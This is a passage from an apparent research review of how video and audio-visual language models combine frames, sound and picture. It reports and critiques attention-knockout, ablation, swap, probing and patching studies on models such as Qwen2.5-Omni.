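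Kim and colleagues also examined failures on two tasks. Information reached the wrong option by much the same route as it reached the right one in successful cases, so the route doesn't show that the model reasoned correctly. Blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less likely in one group of failures, which suggests that the model had combined the frames badly. In the other group it made the wrong answer more likely, and they infer that the model was relying on static cues.

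Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, avoided the selection by scoring every item, including those the model got wrong. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B a video with two Italian descriptions, one containing a small error, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. When they blocked information from flowing from the video to the question and both options, Qwen's accuracy on questions about causes fell from 81% to about 65%, close to the 62% it scored with no video. On spatial questions it fell from 67% to 55%, against 54% without video. Almost all of the video's contribution to accuracy therefore passed through the text of the prompt. Most of it passed through the options, since blocking only the instruction to choose a description changed accuracy by less than a point.

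Testa and colleagues report that the block had a smaller effect on items about time. It removed all of the accuracy Qwen had gained from the video on those items, but that gain was small, from 39% to 43%. The scoring method is a likely cause of the low accuracy. The same model got 77% on these items when it could answer with a letter. With whole sentences, it chose correctly in only 13% of the items marked by "while", and did about as badly without the video.

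The width of the window matters because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so information blocked in one layer can cross in the next. Kim and colleagues saw only marginal changes with a window of one layer, but large changes with windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers. They also extended the block gradually from the first layer forward and from the last layer backward, and accuracy fell substantially only when the block covered the early-to-middle layers. Testa and colleagues prevented information from crossing in another layer by blocking all layers at once. A wider window locates an effect less precisely. With a window of 9 layers, a fall in accuracy centred on layer 10 could come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14.

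Most of the tests were multiple choice, so the prompt already contained the right words, whereas a captioning model has to produce them itself. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues removed the options from three tasks and had the model complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the". As in the multiple-choice tests, the probability of the answer started to rise at about layer 20, and blocking attention between frames lowered it. But in the last stage of the route, the evidence reached the final token partly from the question and partly straight from the video, instead of through the options.

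The route that information took changed again in longer answers. Kim and colleagues asked the model what was happening in a video and traced the information behind each verb in its reply, such as "swings" and "runs". For the first verb, the information came mainly through the question. As the reply grew, the final token drew more on verbs already in the reply and less on the video and the question. Some of the video's information reached the final token through those earlier verbs. An early mistake in a caption can therefore become part of the evidence for later words.

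### Where the frame order comes from

Shi and colleagues had found the same sequence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B two months earlier. With a five-layer window, blocking attention between frames did the most damage near layer 10, and blocking the question from reading the frames did the most near layer 15. They also let the question's tokens read only one frame at a time. Qwen merges its 8 input frames into 4. Reading only the first merged frame lowered the answer's probability by over 8% on multiple-choice questions, while reading only the last usually lowered it by less than 2%. Tokens in this model can read only earlier tokens, so the last frame can collect information from all the others. Some information is still lost, since accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points on the four question formats of TempCompass when the question could read only the last frame throughout layers 10 to 20.

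They concluded that the model gets the order of events from this one-way attention and hardly uses the position indices. Reversing the indices lowered the answer's probability by less than 2%, while reversing the frames lowered it by up to 15%. Rahman's results show that this conclusion does not hold for every model. Molmo2 follows the indices when they conflict with the pictures. Its picture tokens attend in both directions, so one-way attention cannot supply the order.

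Rahman also trained a probe to recover frame order from the internal states of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The probe's score rose from 0.27 at layer 3 to 0.84 by layer 20, which fits the idea that the model computes the order in its middle layers. The score did not rise when the position indices were reversed, yet the model still answered 87% of questions about changing properties correctly, down from 94%. The answers may therefore not depend on the frame order that the probe recovers.

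Some of the evidence about time may disappear before the language model receives it, and blocking attention in the language model cannot reveal that loss. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) used probes on InternVideo2, an encoder that processes frames together. The probes found information about the direction of time in the earlier layers, but after training to match video with language, this information declined in the later ones. In the 6-billion-parameter version, probe accuracy fell almost to chance. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* examines one model whose encoder design prevents attention between frame groups, so that attention is exactly zero in all 32 layers.

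### Does the answer survive to the last layer?

Kim and colleagues trace failures to the early layers, where the model combines frames. Shin and colleagues argue that models can also work out the right order and then lose it. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, on 50 clips and their reversed copies, with yes-or-no questions whose answers flip when the clip is reversed. At each layer they compared the final token's state, h, in the two runs:

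difference = |h_forward − h_reversed| / |h_forward|

In all three models, the difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank. The peak was much weaker when the question was whether the video was filmed indoors or whether a week has seven days, so it depends on the question as well as the clips. Blocking the final token's attention did the most harm around the same layers. In one example, the logit lens showed that the right answer for the reversed clip scored higher at an intermediate layer, but the wrong one scored higher at the end.

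The difference between the two clips' states may shrink without information being lost, because the last layers have to turn the state into a single "yes" or "no", and much of what separates the clips is irrelevant to that answer. Better evidence of lost information comes from an experiment in which Shin and colleagues took the difference at the peak layer and added it to the final token's state in later layers, without retraining. All three models improved on questions about time, with little effect on other questions. But the added vector also pushes the forward clip's answer away from the reversed clip's answer, which could help even if no information had been lost. Adding the same vector before the peak, or adding one of equal length from an unrelated pair of clips, would help separate the two explanations.

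## Removing, corrupting and swapping sound and picture

Most of the models in the experiments above received pictures but no sound. When a model receives both, researchers can remove, damage or replace either one and measure how much each change affects the model's caption or answer. These tests also work on commercial models whose internals are private. The results seem to contradict each other, since some models depend mainly on sound while others use the picture to answer questions about sound.

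### A captioning model that follows the sound

In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested LAVCap, which combines sound and picture features and passes them to a language model that writes the caption. LAVCap was trained on AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips with human-written captions describing what can be heard. The model cannot run with an input missing, so the researchers used black or white frames to simulate a missing picture and silence to simulate missing sound. They also tried random noise, and pictures or sound from a different clip.

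They used several standard measures, all of which compare a caption with reference captions:

- CIDEr counts the phrases of one to four words that a caption shares with the references, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset.
- BLEU is the share of the caption's phrases that appear in a reference.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both captions contain in the same order.
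- METEOR matches single words and accepts synonyms.
- SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.
- SPIDEr is the average of CIDEr and SPICE.

CIDEr is the most informative metric here because it gives much more weight to a word like "siren" than to "a" or "is". It is not a percentage and can exceed 1. The table gives CIDEr scores for the original LAVCap and for a version that Ishikawa and colleagues retrained, each tested on its own kind of caption.

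| What the model receives | Trained and tested on AudioCaps | Trained and tested on AudioVisualCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Original sound and picture | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| White frames | 0.674 | 0.018 |
| Pictures from another clip | 0.566 | 0.049 |
| Silence | 0.333 | 0.141 |
| Random noise as sound | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Sound from another clip | 0.140 | 0.137 |

The original model lost 16% of its score when white frames replaced the picture and 59% when silence replaced the sound. It lost 30% with pictures from another clip and 83% with sound from another clip. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that the model has a strong bias toward sound.

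Some of this asymmetry would appear with any model, because the references describe sounds, so a caption gains little by mentioning something that is only visible. When the sound comes from another clip, even a perfect description of the new sound scores badly, since the references still describe the original. Wrong pictures lowered the score more than white frames did, so the model made some use of the picture.

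Ishikawa and colleagues suspected that the training captions had caused the bias, so they created a dataset with new ones, called AudioVisualCaps. They used an image-captioning model to describe the frames of each AudioCaps clip. For the test clips, a language model merged this description with the original sound caption, and people checked the result. For the training clips, the researchers joined the two captions with "and". On the new test captions, the retrained LAVCap scored 0.665, compared with 0.204 for the original.

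They call the retrained model's use of the two inputs symmetric. It no longer relies more on sound, but it now seems to rely more on the picture, since replacing the video with white frames removed 97% of its score and replacing the audio with silence removed 79%. The training captions are therefore a likely cause of the original bias. However, the reference captions changed at the same time, and a missing picture lowers the score more under the new ones.

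The score of 0.018 is also strange. With white frames, the retrained model still received the whole soundtrack, and about half of each reference described the sound. A model that used sound and picture evenly should have kept a good part of its score. This one apparently stopped describing the sound properly when it had no picture.

### Reliance and compensation

A removal test scores a model after it has used the remaining input to compensate for the missing one, as Qwen2.5-Omni did for caption words such as "baby". The drop in score is therefore the model's reliance on the missing input minus whatever it recovers from the other.

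LAVCap's results show signs of this. With silence, the original model scored 0.333, more than twice its score with the wrong sound, so it could evidently guess some of the sounds from the picture. To estimate how much evidence the two inputs share, we also need the score with both missing, which Ishikawa and colleagues did not measure. If it were 0, with removal losses of 0.47 for sound and 0.13 for the picture, either input could supply the remaining 0.20 of the score. Shapley values would divide that 0.20 equally, giving 0.57 for sound and 0.23 for the picture.

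Swapping makes it harder for the model to compensate, because the input looks normal and the model is less likely to ignore it. But swapping also adds misleading evidence, so performance can drop by more than the model's normal reliance on the original evidence would explain. Replacing the soundtrack with silence may therefore understate how much a model uses sound, while replacing it with another clip's soundtrack may overstate it.

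### Questions about what is visible and audible

A model can leave things out of a caption, but a direct question makes it commit to an answer. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh et al., 2024) contains 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos, nearly half of which had soundtracks from other videos. The questions are about whether a visible object is making a sound, whether an audible object is visible, or whether sound and picture match. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. Most of the six models tested scored close to that, and Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to practically every question.

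Several of these models did better with less input. On questions about sound, OneLLM's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 59.6% when it received only the sound, and Video-LLaMA's from 50.2% to 58.4%. This is partly because some early "audio-visual" models, including Video-LLaMA and PandaGPT, had never been trained on audio. Training Video-LLaMA's audio connection on captioned sounds and then fine-tuning the model raised its accuracy on the same questions to 77.3%.

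Those results are now out of date. *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (2026) reports much higher scores for newer models. It also includes vision-language models that receive a transcript of any speech but no sound.

| Model | Is the object making a sound? (%) | Is the object visible? (%) | Do they match? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT, tested in 2024 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 51.2 |
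| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 79.8 | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion | 75.7 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, 9 billion | 79.4 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 with a speech transcript, 30 billion | 68.3 | 86.8 | 61.3 |

The last row is a control. A model without audio input answered 68.3% of the questions about sound correctly, only seven points below the version with audio. The two scored almost the same on matching sound to picture. A score in the seventies is therefore weak evidence that a model used the audio.

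Selvakumar and colleagues criticise AVHBench for a different reason. On the questions about sound, they report 75.6% accuracy with both inputs and 73.0% without the picture, and conclude that the picture does not mislead the models. But the picture can mislead a model without lowering its average accuracy. All these questions are about visible objects, half of them making a sound and half silent. If seeing an object makes a model more likely to answer "yes", accuracy rises for the objects making a sound and falls for the silent ones, and the two changes can cancel out.

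The figures in *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 98.8% of the sounding objects, but only 60.8% of its "yes" answers were correct. With equal numbers of sounding and silent objects, it must have answered "yes" for about 64% of the silent ones. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* describes a more direct test, in which researchers mute a visible object and ask whether its sound is present. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 both had difficulty detecting that the sound was missing.

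### When sound and picture disagree

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) asked models what each clip shows and what can be heard in it. They selected 658 clips in which a single visible object makes the only sound, then made a mismatched copy of each by swapping in a different sound, such as a dog's bark over footage of a church bell. The model chooses its answer from a list of labels, and the dataset has 49 labels in total. On a mismatched clip, the right answer to the sound question is the new sound.

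| Model | Picture question: matched, mismatched (%) | Sound question: matched, mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9, 95.3 | 60.4, 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9, 94.1 | 59.2, 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion parameters | 92.9, 83.7 | 57.4, 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion | 76.7, 58.7 | 46.6, 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion, fine-tuned | 94.7, 94.4 | 88.1, 79.8 |

When the sound contradicted the picture, the Gemini models, which date from 2025 or earlier, were still nearly as good at naming what they saw, but their accuracy on sound questions collapsed. Size did not help, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni did worse on mismatched sounds than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. The smaller model was also the only untuned one in the table to lose more than ten points on the picture question, so sound influenced its answers even about the picture.

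Replacing the sound in the matched clips with silence raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the sound question from 46.6% to 54.4%. The question no longer had a proper answer, but the object that made the sound was always visible, so the model could infer what it should have heard. The model could also use the sound without the picture. With black frames, it still named 33.7% of the sounds, far more than guessing would achieve. A removal test alone would suggest that the sound was harmful, because the model was less accurate with both inputs than with the picture alone.

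False text had an even larger effect. When Chen and colleagues put a wrong caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell to 37.8% on the picture question and 12.0% on the sound question. Comparing only sound with picture can therefore miss the most influential input.

### Separating the two effects

Changing one input at a time measures its effect only in combination with whatever the other input happens to be. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, instead take two clips with the same question but different answers, and test all four combinations of their pictures and sounds. For instance, the answer to "Is there a cello sound?" might be "yes" for clip A and "no" for clip B. For each combination, they calculate a margin, m, which is the log-probability of A's answer minus that of B's. With the picture's source written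 first and the sound's second, the effects are

sound effect = ½ [ m(A, A) − m(A, B) + m(B, A) − m(B, B) ]

picture effect = ½ [ m(A, A) − m(B, A) + m(A, B) − m(B, B) ]

Suppose the margins are 4 for A's picture and sound, −1 for A's picture with B's sound, 2 for B's picture with A's sound, and −3 for B's picture and sound. The sound effect is ½(5 + 5) = 5 and the picture effect is ½(2 + 2) = 2. The picture's share of the total is 2/7, or about 29%, but it should be zero on a question about sound.

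This design avoids the problem with AVHBench's average, because a general tendency to say "yes" adds the same amount to all four margins and cancels out in the subtraction. The four margins also give an interaction term, ½ [ m(A, A) − m(A, B) − m(B, A) + m(B, B) ], which measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. This term is 0 in the example.

Ma and Lin applied this to questions about music videos from the MUSIC-AVQA dataset. For models based on Qwen2.5-Omni and for MiniCPM-o 2.6, the picture's share on sound questions was close to one half, meaning that the picture changed the answer about as much as the sound did. Random noise in both effects would also give a share near one half, but Ma and Lin report checks that rule this out. Further training with rewards for correct answers did not fix the models' reliance on the picture, which is understandable, because in ordinary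 clips a model gets the same reward for seeing a cello as for hearing it.

They then trained a model on all four combinations, with the correct answer always matching the input named in the question. On new questions, this cut the picture's share by 59.9%. When sound and picture supported different answers, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. Chen and colleagues also trained on mismatched clips. In both cases, a bias that had survived ordinary training shrank considerably once it no longer helped the model on the training clips.

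### Speech recognition under noise

Speech recognisers that also read lips are a good test of how models weigh two inputs, because researchers can make the sound gradually worse. Cappellazzo and colleagues studied six of them on two benchmarks, LRS2 (BBC programmes) and LRS3 (TED talks). Their method, Dr. SHAP-AV, adapts MM-SHAP to speech. It calculates a Shapley value, φ, for the effect of every sound or picture feature on the log-probability of every output token, and then reports

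sound's share = Σ |φ| over the sound features / Σ |φ| over all features

where both sums also run over the output tokens. At −10 decibels, the highest noise level, the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech. The table gives sound's share on LRS2, in per cent, with a babble of other voices as the noise.

| Model | Clean speech | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 46.0 |
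| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 88.3 |

On LRS3, sound's share for most models fell from 63% to 73% with clean speech to about 38% to 46% at −10 decibels. Auto-AVSR's share again hardly changed. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest this is because it combines the two inputs with fixed weights, while the others use attention and can adjust. They had expected models to depend almost entirely on lips in such heavy noise, and they describe the remaining share as a persistent bias toward sound.

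The balance between sound and picture also shifted over the course of the transcript. On the 20 longest LRS3 recordings, sound's share in clean speech rose from 65% at the start to 71% at the end for Whisper-Flamingo, and from 63% to 72% for Omni-AVSR. In heavy noise, it fell until about the middle and then rose again, perhaps because the words already transcribed helped the models interpret the noisy sound. For AV-HuBERT, it varied by less than three percentage points.

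The shares are hard to interpret because the method ignores the sign of each value. Suppose two sound features have values of 0.6 and 0.2, and two picture features have values of 0.3 and −0.3. The picture gets 43% of the total although its net effect is zero. Noisy sound that pushes a model toward the wrong word also counts as reliance on sound. Such reliance may still be a fault, but a 40% share does not mean that the sound supplied 40% of the useful evidence. There is also no independent standard for what the share should be, since speech under heavy noise is still partly audible.

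Cappellazzo and colleagues reduced the advantage that a modality gains from having more features. Three of the models receive equal numbers of sound and picture features, and for Whisper-Flamingo the researchers masked sound features in pairs to match the slower video. Even so, Whisper-Flamingo's sound share at −10 decibels was 88% on LRS2 and 40% on LRS3, so the model's design alone does not determine the balance between sound and picture. The researchers attribute the difference to a lip-reading component trained only on LRS3.

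A removal test on the same models gave more extreme results. With clean speech, removing the video of the lips hardly changed the number of wrong words, while removing the sound multiplied it by 10 to 100 for most models. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, which had also been trained on lip-reading alone, performed better without sound. The other four may have done worse partly because they had never been trained without it. Removal tests therefore measure how well a model can handle a missing input as well as how much it normally relies on each one.

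### Not hearing and not using what is heard

As with the siren in the street scene, a model that answers a sound question from the picture may have missed the sound or failed to use it. Simple listening tests help show whether it missed the sound, because they require little reasoning. *AV-Odyssey Bench* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave models pairs of sounds and asked which was louder, higher or longer, and also had them count sounds. The sounds in each pair were very different. In the pitch test, for example, one was between 100 and 500 hertz and the other between 1,000 and 2,000.

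Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% on counting and 84% on length, but only 60% on loudness and 52% on pitch, where guessing gives 50%. None of the seven models exceeded 62% on loudness or 58% on pitch. With 100 questions per task, most of those scores are indistinguishable from guessing.

Later work found similar problems in models from 2025. In *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it*, Carone, Roman and Ripollés (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni on rhythm, melody and harmony tasks, using both recordings and MIDI, a format that lists the notes. A model that succeeds with MIDI but fails with the recording can do the task but cannot extract the necessary information from the audio. *SonicBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 12 physical attributes of sound, including pitch, loudness and location.

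Models with these results may still recognize everyday sounds, because identifying a siren requires different information from comparing two tones. GPT-4o transcribed speech well in 2024 but scored only 58% on Gong and colleagues' pitch test.

Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning provides better evidence about everyday sounds. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni named only 33.7% of the sounds with black frames, so a contradictory picture cannot explain all of its failures. After light fine-tuning, it named 82.5% with black frames and 79.8% with a mismatched picture. The original model probably contained the information but had not learned to turn it into the right answer. But the training clips came from the same collection as the test clips and covered similar kinds of sound, so the model may also have become better at recognizing them. Distinguishing these explanations requires measurements at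 the sound tokens.

### Why studies find opposite biases

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, note that reports conflict on whether extra modalities help or harm a model's reasoning, and attribute this to a lack of controlled tests. In the studies of sound and picture, much of the conflict comes from differences in task and training. Sound carries almost all the information in speech, and many speech sounds look alike on the lips, so a speech recogniser trained on both can be expected to rely more on sound. LAVCap learned from captions about sounds, whereas many audio-visual language models start from models that already handled pictures, which may explain why they favour pictures.

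How much a model relies on picture or sound can depend on the question. Fang and colleagues, who found little synergy on questions meant to require both inputs, also applied their decomposition to questions about only the sights or only the sounds in music videos. On questions about what was visible, 75% of the information for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni was unique to the picture and 15% to the sound. On questions about sound, 43% was unique to the picture and 42% to the sound. This near-even split agrees with Ma and Lin's finding of roughly equal effects on questions from the same dataset. For the 3-billion-parameter version, 38% was unique to the picture and 50% to the sound on the same questions about sound.

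Without the sound, the larger model's accuracy on these sound questions fell from 55.2% to 42.1%, and the smaller model's fell from 48.0% to 22.0%. The larger model may be better at guessing a sound from its picture. If so, better vision would make it look less dependent on audio. Fang and colleagues also report that replacing the video with another clip's lowered accuracy more than replacing the sound did, even on questions meant to require both.

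Their near-zero estimates of redundancy are surprising for music videos, where a violin is usually both visible and audible. In Chen and colleagues' clips, the same Qwen model can often name an object from the sound or the picture alone. The datasets and tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suspect that the estimator counts some information as unique to the picture when the sound also contained it.

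The choice of replacement affects the results, as it does when researchers hide parts of a picture. Fang and colleagues replaced the missing input's internal features with random values with the same average and spread as real ones. Cappellazzo and colleagues set features to zero, and Ishikawa and colleagues used silence or blank frames. LAVCap scored 0.333 with silence but 0.226 with random noise, so the apparent importance of sound depended on what replaced it. We have no common scale for comparing how much a white frame removes from the picture with how much silence removes from the sound.

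## Tracing sound and picture inside audio-visual language models

Between April and June 2026, three teams published measurements of what sound and picture tokens contain or how their information reaches the output. All three studied the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 36 layers, but they disagree about where the model combines sound and picture.

### Sounds that the model detects but leaves out

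Selvakumar and colleagues tested captions for 500 clips from AudioCaps. Half of the clips kept their own sound. For the rest, software compared written descriptions of the pictures and soundtracks, then paired each video with a soundtrack that nobody could guess from the picture. For example, a video of a bird on a wire got the sound of a man talking over running water. The prompt was "describe what you see and hear". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each caption with reference descriptions and scored sound and picture separately. Its sound scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those of two graduate students, who also judged from the text alone.

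Qwen2.5-Omni's captions scored 60% for sound on the matched clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. To find out whether the missing sounds had reached the language model, the researchers applied the logit lens to the sound tokens. In the last five layers, the tokens decoded to words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. Words for the source of a sound appeared more consistently than words for actions, and descriptions such as "light music" were rare. The judge gave the decoded words 61.4% for how well they covered the reference sounds. On mismatched clips, the gap between decoded words and captions was larger for MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75.4% and 22.1%) and smaller for VideoLLaMA 2.1 (59.9% and 34.1%).

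Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the sounds but fail to use them when writing captions. That is probably right for many clips, but the two scores don't measure the same thing. The 61.4% for decoded words measures recall, the share of real sounds that appear. The 23% for captions also falls when the model invents a sound. In one example from the judge's instructions, a caption gets 0.25 for correctly mentioning a drill, missing some music and a man's voice, and adding birds, rustling and a sigh. If the only sound in a clip were a siren, a caption that listed a siren, an engine and a barking dog would have perfect recall but lose marks for the engine and the dog.

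The decoded words also have many more chances to be right than captions do. At 40 milliseconds per token, a ten-second clip has about 250 sound tokens, each with a decoded word at every layer, while a caption usually names a few sounds. Common words such as "man" or "speaking" would match some references by chance. A fairer comparison would score captions by recall too, and measure how often the decoded words from one clip match the sounds of another.

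The mismatched clips rule out the possibility that correctly decoded words come from the pictures. Sound tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni can draw on pictures from the same stretch of video, but in these clips the pictures are unrelated to the new soundtrack. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some sounds reach the language model but are left out of the caption. It doesn't support the figure of 38 percentage points as the size of that loss.

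Later work found a similar gap without decoding internal states. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept text, pictures, sound and sometimes other inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the models could still extract information from each one, but they became worse at answering questions that depended on that information. When each model described an input in words and then answered with both the description and the original input available, accuracy rose by 7.29% on average.

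This could mean that the description turned unused information into a form the model could use. However, the model wrote each description from one input alone, so a picture could not interfere when it described the sound. An and colleagues also found that text received much more attention than sound or picture tokens, even when the text was unrelated to the question. A description might therefore help simply because it is text.

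### Blocking vision in the late layers

Selvakumar and colleagues next used attention knockout to find which layers carry sound and picture information into the caption. They blocked attention from the generated words to either the sound tokens or the picture tokens, across windows of nine layers. They used separate prompts for what the model could see and what it could hear. The table gives approximate changes relative to the score without blocking.

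| Clips and prompt | Sound tokens blocked | Picture tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, "what you see" | No clear change | 10% lower, from layer 15 on |
| Matched, "what you hear" | 10% lower | 10% lower |
| Mismatched, "what you see" | No clear change | Up to 40% lower in the final layers |
| Mismatched, "what you hear" | Up to 50% lower in the final layers | About 50% recovered in the final layers |

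On matched clips, either input could largely make up for the other. On mismatched clips, blocking the picture in the final layers improved descriptions of the sound. The researchers say that this recovers about 50% "relative performance" and approaches the level for matched clips. A score of 23% would rise to about 42% if that means recovering half of the lost accuracy, or to about 35% if it means multiplying the score by one and a half. Either would be a large improvement, even though blocking the picture adds no information about the sound.

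Blocking the picture tokens improved descriptions of the sound but made descriptions of the picture worse. This suggests that, in captioning, the late layers still carry picture content into the words, and that this content displaces the sound. Blocking these tokens also raises the attention weights on everything else, so the improvement could in principle come from a general change in attention, but such a change would be unlikely to improve one kind of description and worsen the other.

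VideoLLaMA 2.1 behaved similarly, and lost nearly all its ability to describe the picture when the researchers blocked picture tokens on mismatched clips. The results for MiniCPM-o 2.6 were less clear. Blocking the picture improved its descriptions of sound even on matched clips, but the gain on mismatched clips was smaller than in the other models. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the transfer in MiniCPM-o covers more layers than their nine-layer window could block.

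### A bias inherited from vision models?

Selvakumar and colleagues tested whether the preference for pictures comes from the vision-language models that many audio-visual models start from. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with its vision-language base model, Qwen2.5-VL. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe a video's sound. For each token Qwen2.5-Omni generated, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same instruction, the video without its sound and the text so far, and checked how highly it ranked that token.

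Among tokens that described sounds, 66% were the base model's first choice and another 19% were its second or third. One clip showed a helicopter flying over a city, while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", and those words matched the base model's first choices. It also mentioned the child, and the base model ranked those tokens lower, as expected if they came from the sound. The result was similar for InternOmni, which is built directly on the vision-language model InternVL. About 71% of its sound-related tokens were InternVL's first choice, and 90% were in the top three.

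The 85% for Qwen2.5-Omni overstates how much the picture determines, because the base model also received the words already written. After "the sound of a heli", almost any language model would predict the rest of "helicopter" without a video. Running the base model without the video would show how many of these tokens it can predict from text alone. The comparison also covered matched clips, where the picture often suggests the correct sound.

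If a model agrees with its base model, that doesn't prove it inherited the bias either, since both may have learned similar habits from similar captions. Selvakumar and colleagues say the bias could come from the starting model or from training data dominated by pictures. Other evidence points to training. Chen and colleagues reduced the preference for pictures by training on mismatched combinations, as did Ma and Lin, and LAVCap, which learned from captions about sounds, has the opposite bias. To separate the effects of the starting model and the later data, researchers could train two models on the same audio-visual clips, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from a text-only model.

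### The route to a multiple-choice answer

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, June 2026) reported that sound and picture have their effect much earlier. Its main test used AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people talking in videos. A typical question asks what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket, so the model has to find a moment in the picture and then use the sound at that moment. The model answers with a single letter.

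The researchers first examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. In most layers it attended mainly to text, but attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high. The extra attention went to a few picture tokens, usually the first in a frame, which had become attention sinks. Their vectors were unusually long, with extreme values in the same dimensions as those of a sink in the system prompt (the fixed text before the user's input). That text sink had appeared by layer 15, well before the picture sinks appeared at layer 31.

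To test whether this late attention carried anything useful, they blocked it from layer 31 to the end.

| Attention blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24 |
| Last token to picture | 42.24 |
| All text to picture | 42.31 |
| All text to picture and sound | 42.52 |

The model's accuracy started about 17 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and it did not fall. Individual answers may still have changed and cancelled out, but the late attention to sound and picture clearly did little for average accuracy.

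Suharitdamrong and colleagues then traced the route of information with seven-layer knockouts, using questions the model had answered correctly. In the early-to-middle layers, frames exchanged information with one another. Sound and picture did too, mostly in tasks that required matching them closely, such as identifying what someone said. Information from both moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token in the late layers. Blocking direct attention from the last token to sound or picture had little effect. Sound and picture thus followed the same route that Kim and colleagues had found for silent video in *Map the Flow*.

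If the information has already moved to the question, deleting the original tokens should have little effect on accuracy. The researchers deleted all sound and picture tokens after layer 26 and, after layer 29, the part of the question that comes before the answer options. Accuracy fell from 50.25% to 49.75% on speech recognition and stayed at 46.6% on visual recognition. On a visual counting task that they had not used to trace the information's route, it fell from 43.9% to 42.9%. The results followed the same pattern for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and two sizes of another model, video-SALMONN 2+.

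The route changed with the layout of the prompt. In some questions from AV-Odyssey, the model received four pictures, then the question, then one sound to match with a picture. Information from the pictures and the question collected at the sound tokens, because the sound came last. Information also flowed from each picture to the letter of its answer option. Blocking the last token from attending to the wrong letters made the right answer more likely, so the options were competing at that stage. In both layouts, information collected at tokens near the end of the prompt, which can attend to everything before them.

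### Sound information in picture tokens

In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, published in May, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) took up the narrower question of which tokens hold the information that passes between sound and picture. They used clips from VGGSound, a collection of YouTube videos with labelled sounds, and gave the models 20 possible labels for each clip.

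A clip counted as audio-dominant if the model gave it the same label with both inputs as with the sound alone, but a different label with the picture alone. It counted as video-dominant if the label with both inputs matched the label from the picture alone but not the one from the sound alone. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, 349 clips were audio-dominant and 548 were video-dominant.

Suppose a clip shows squash, but the picture alone leads the model to answer "tennis", while the sound leads it to "squash". The patching test has three runs:

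1. In the clean run, the model receives both inputs and answers "squash". The researchers save the internal states of the picture tokens.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the sound with zeros, and the model answers "tennis".
3. In the restored run, the sound is still missing, but they copy the saved states into some of the picture tokens.

If "squash" becomes more likely again, those picture tokens must have held information from the sound. The effect is the percentage-point rise in the probability of the clean answer from the corrupted run to the restored run. A second measure is how far the probability of the wrong answer falls.

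Jung and colleagues compared sinks with tokens on the relevant object and with random tokens. They then split the sinks into two equal groups. Cross-modal sinks drew relatively more attention from tokens of the other modality, while unimodal sinks drew relatively more from tokens of their own. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, with the number of restored tokens in brackets.

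| Tokens restored | Sound information in picture tokens (points) | Picture information in sound tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.61 (1,440) | 8.21 (249) |
| Sinks | 6.24 (603) | 5.47 (144) |
| Object tokens | 5.04 (613) | 4.97 (149) |
| Random tokens | 4.24 (603) | 4.56 (144) |
| Cross-modal sinks | 5.58 (301) | 3.03 (72) |
| Unimodal sinks | 0.65 (301) | 1.93 (72) |

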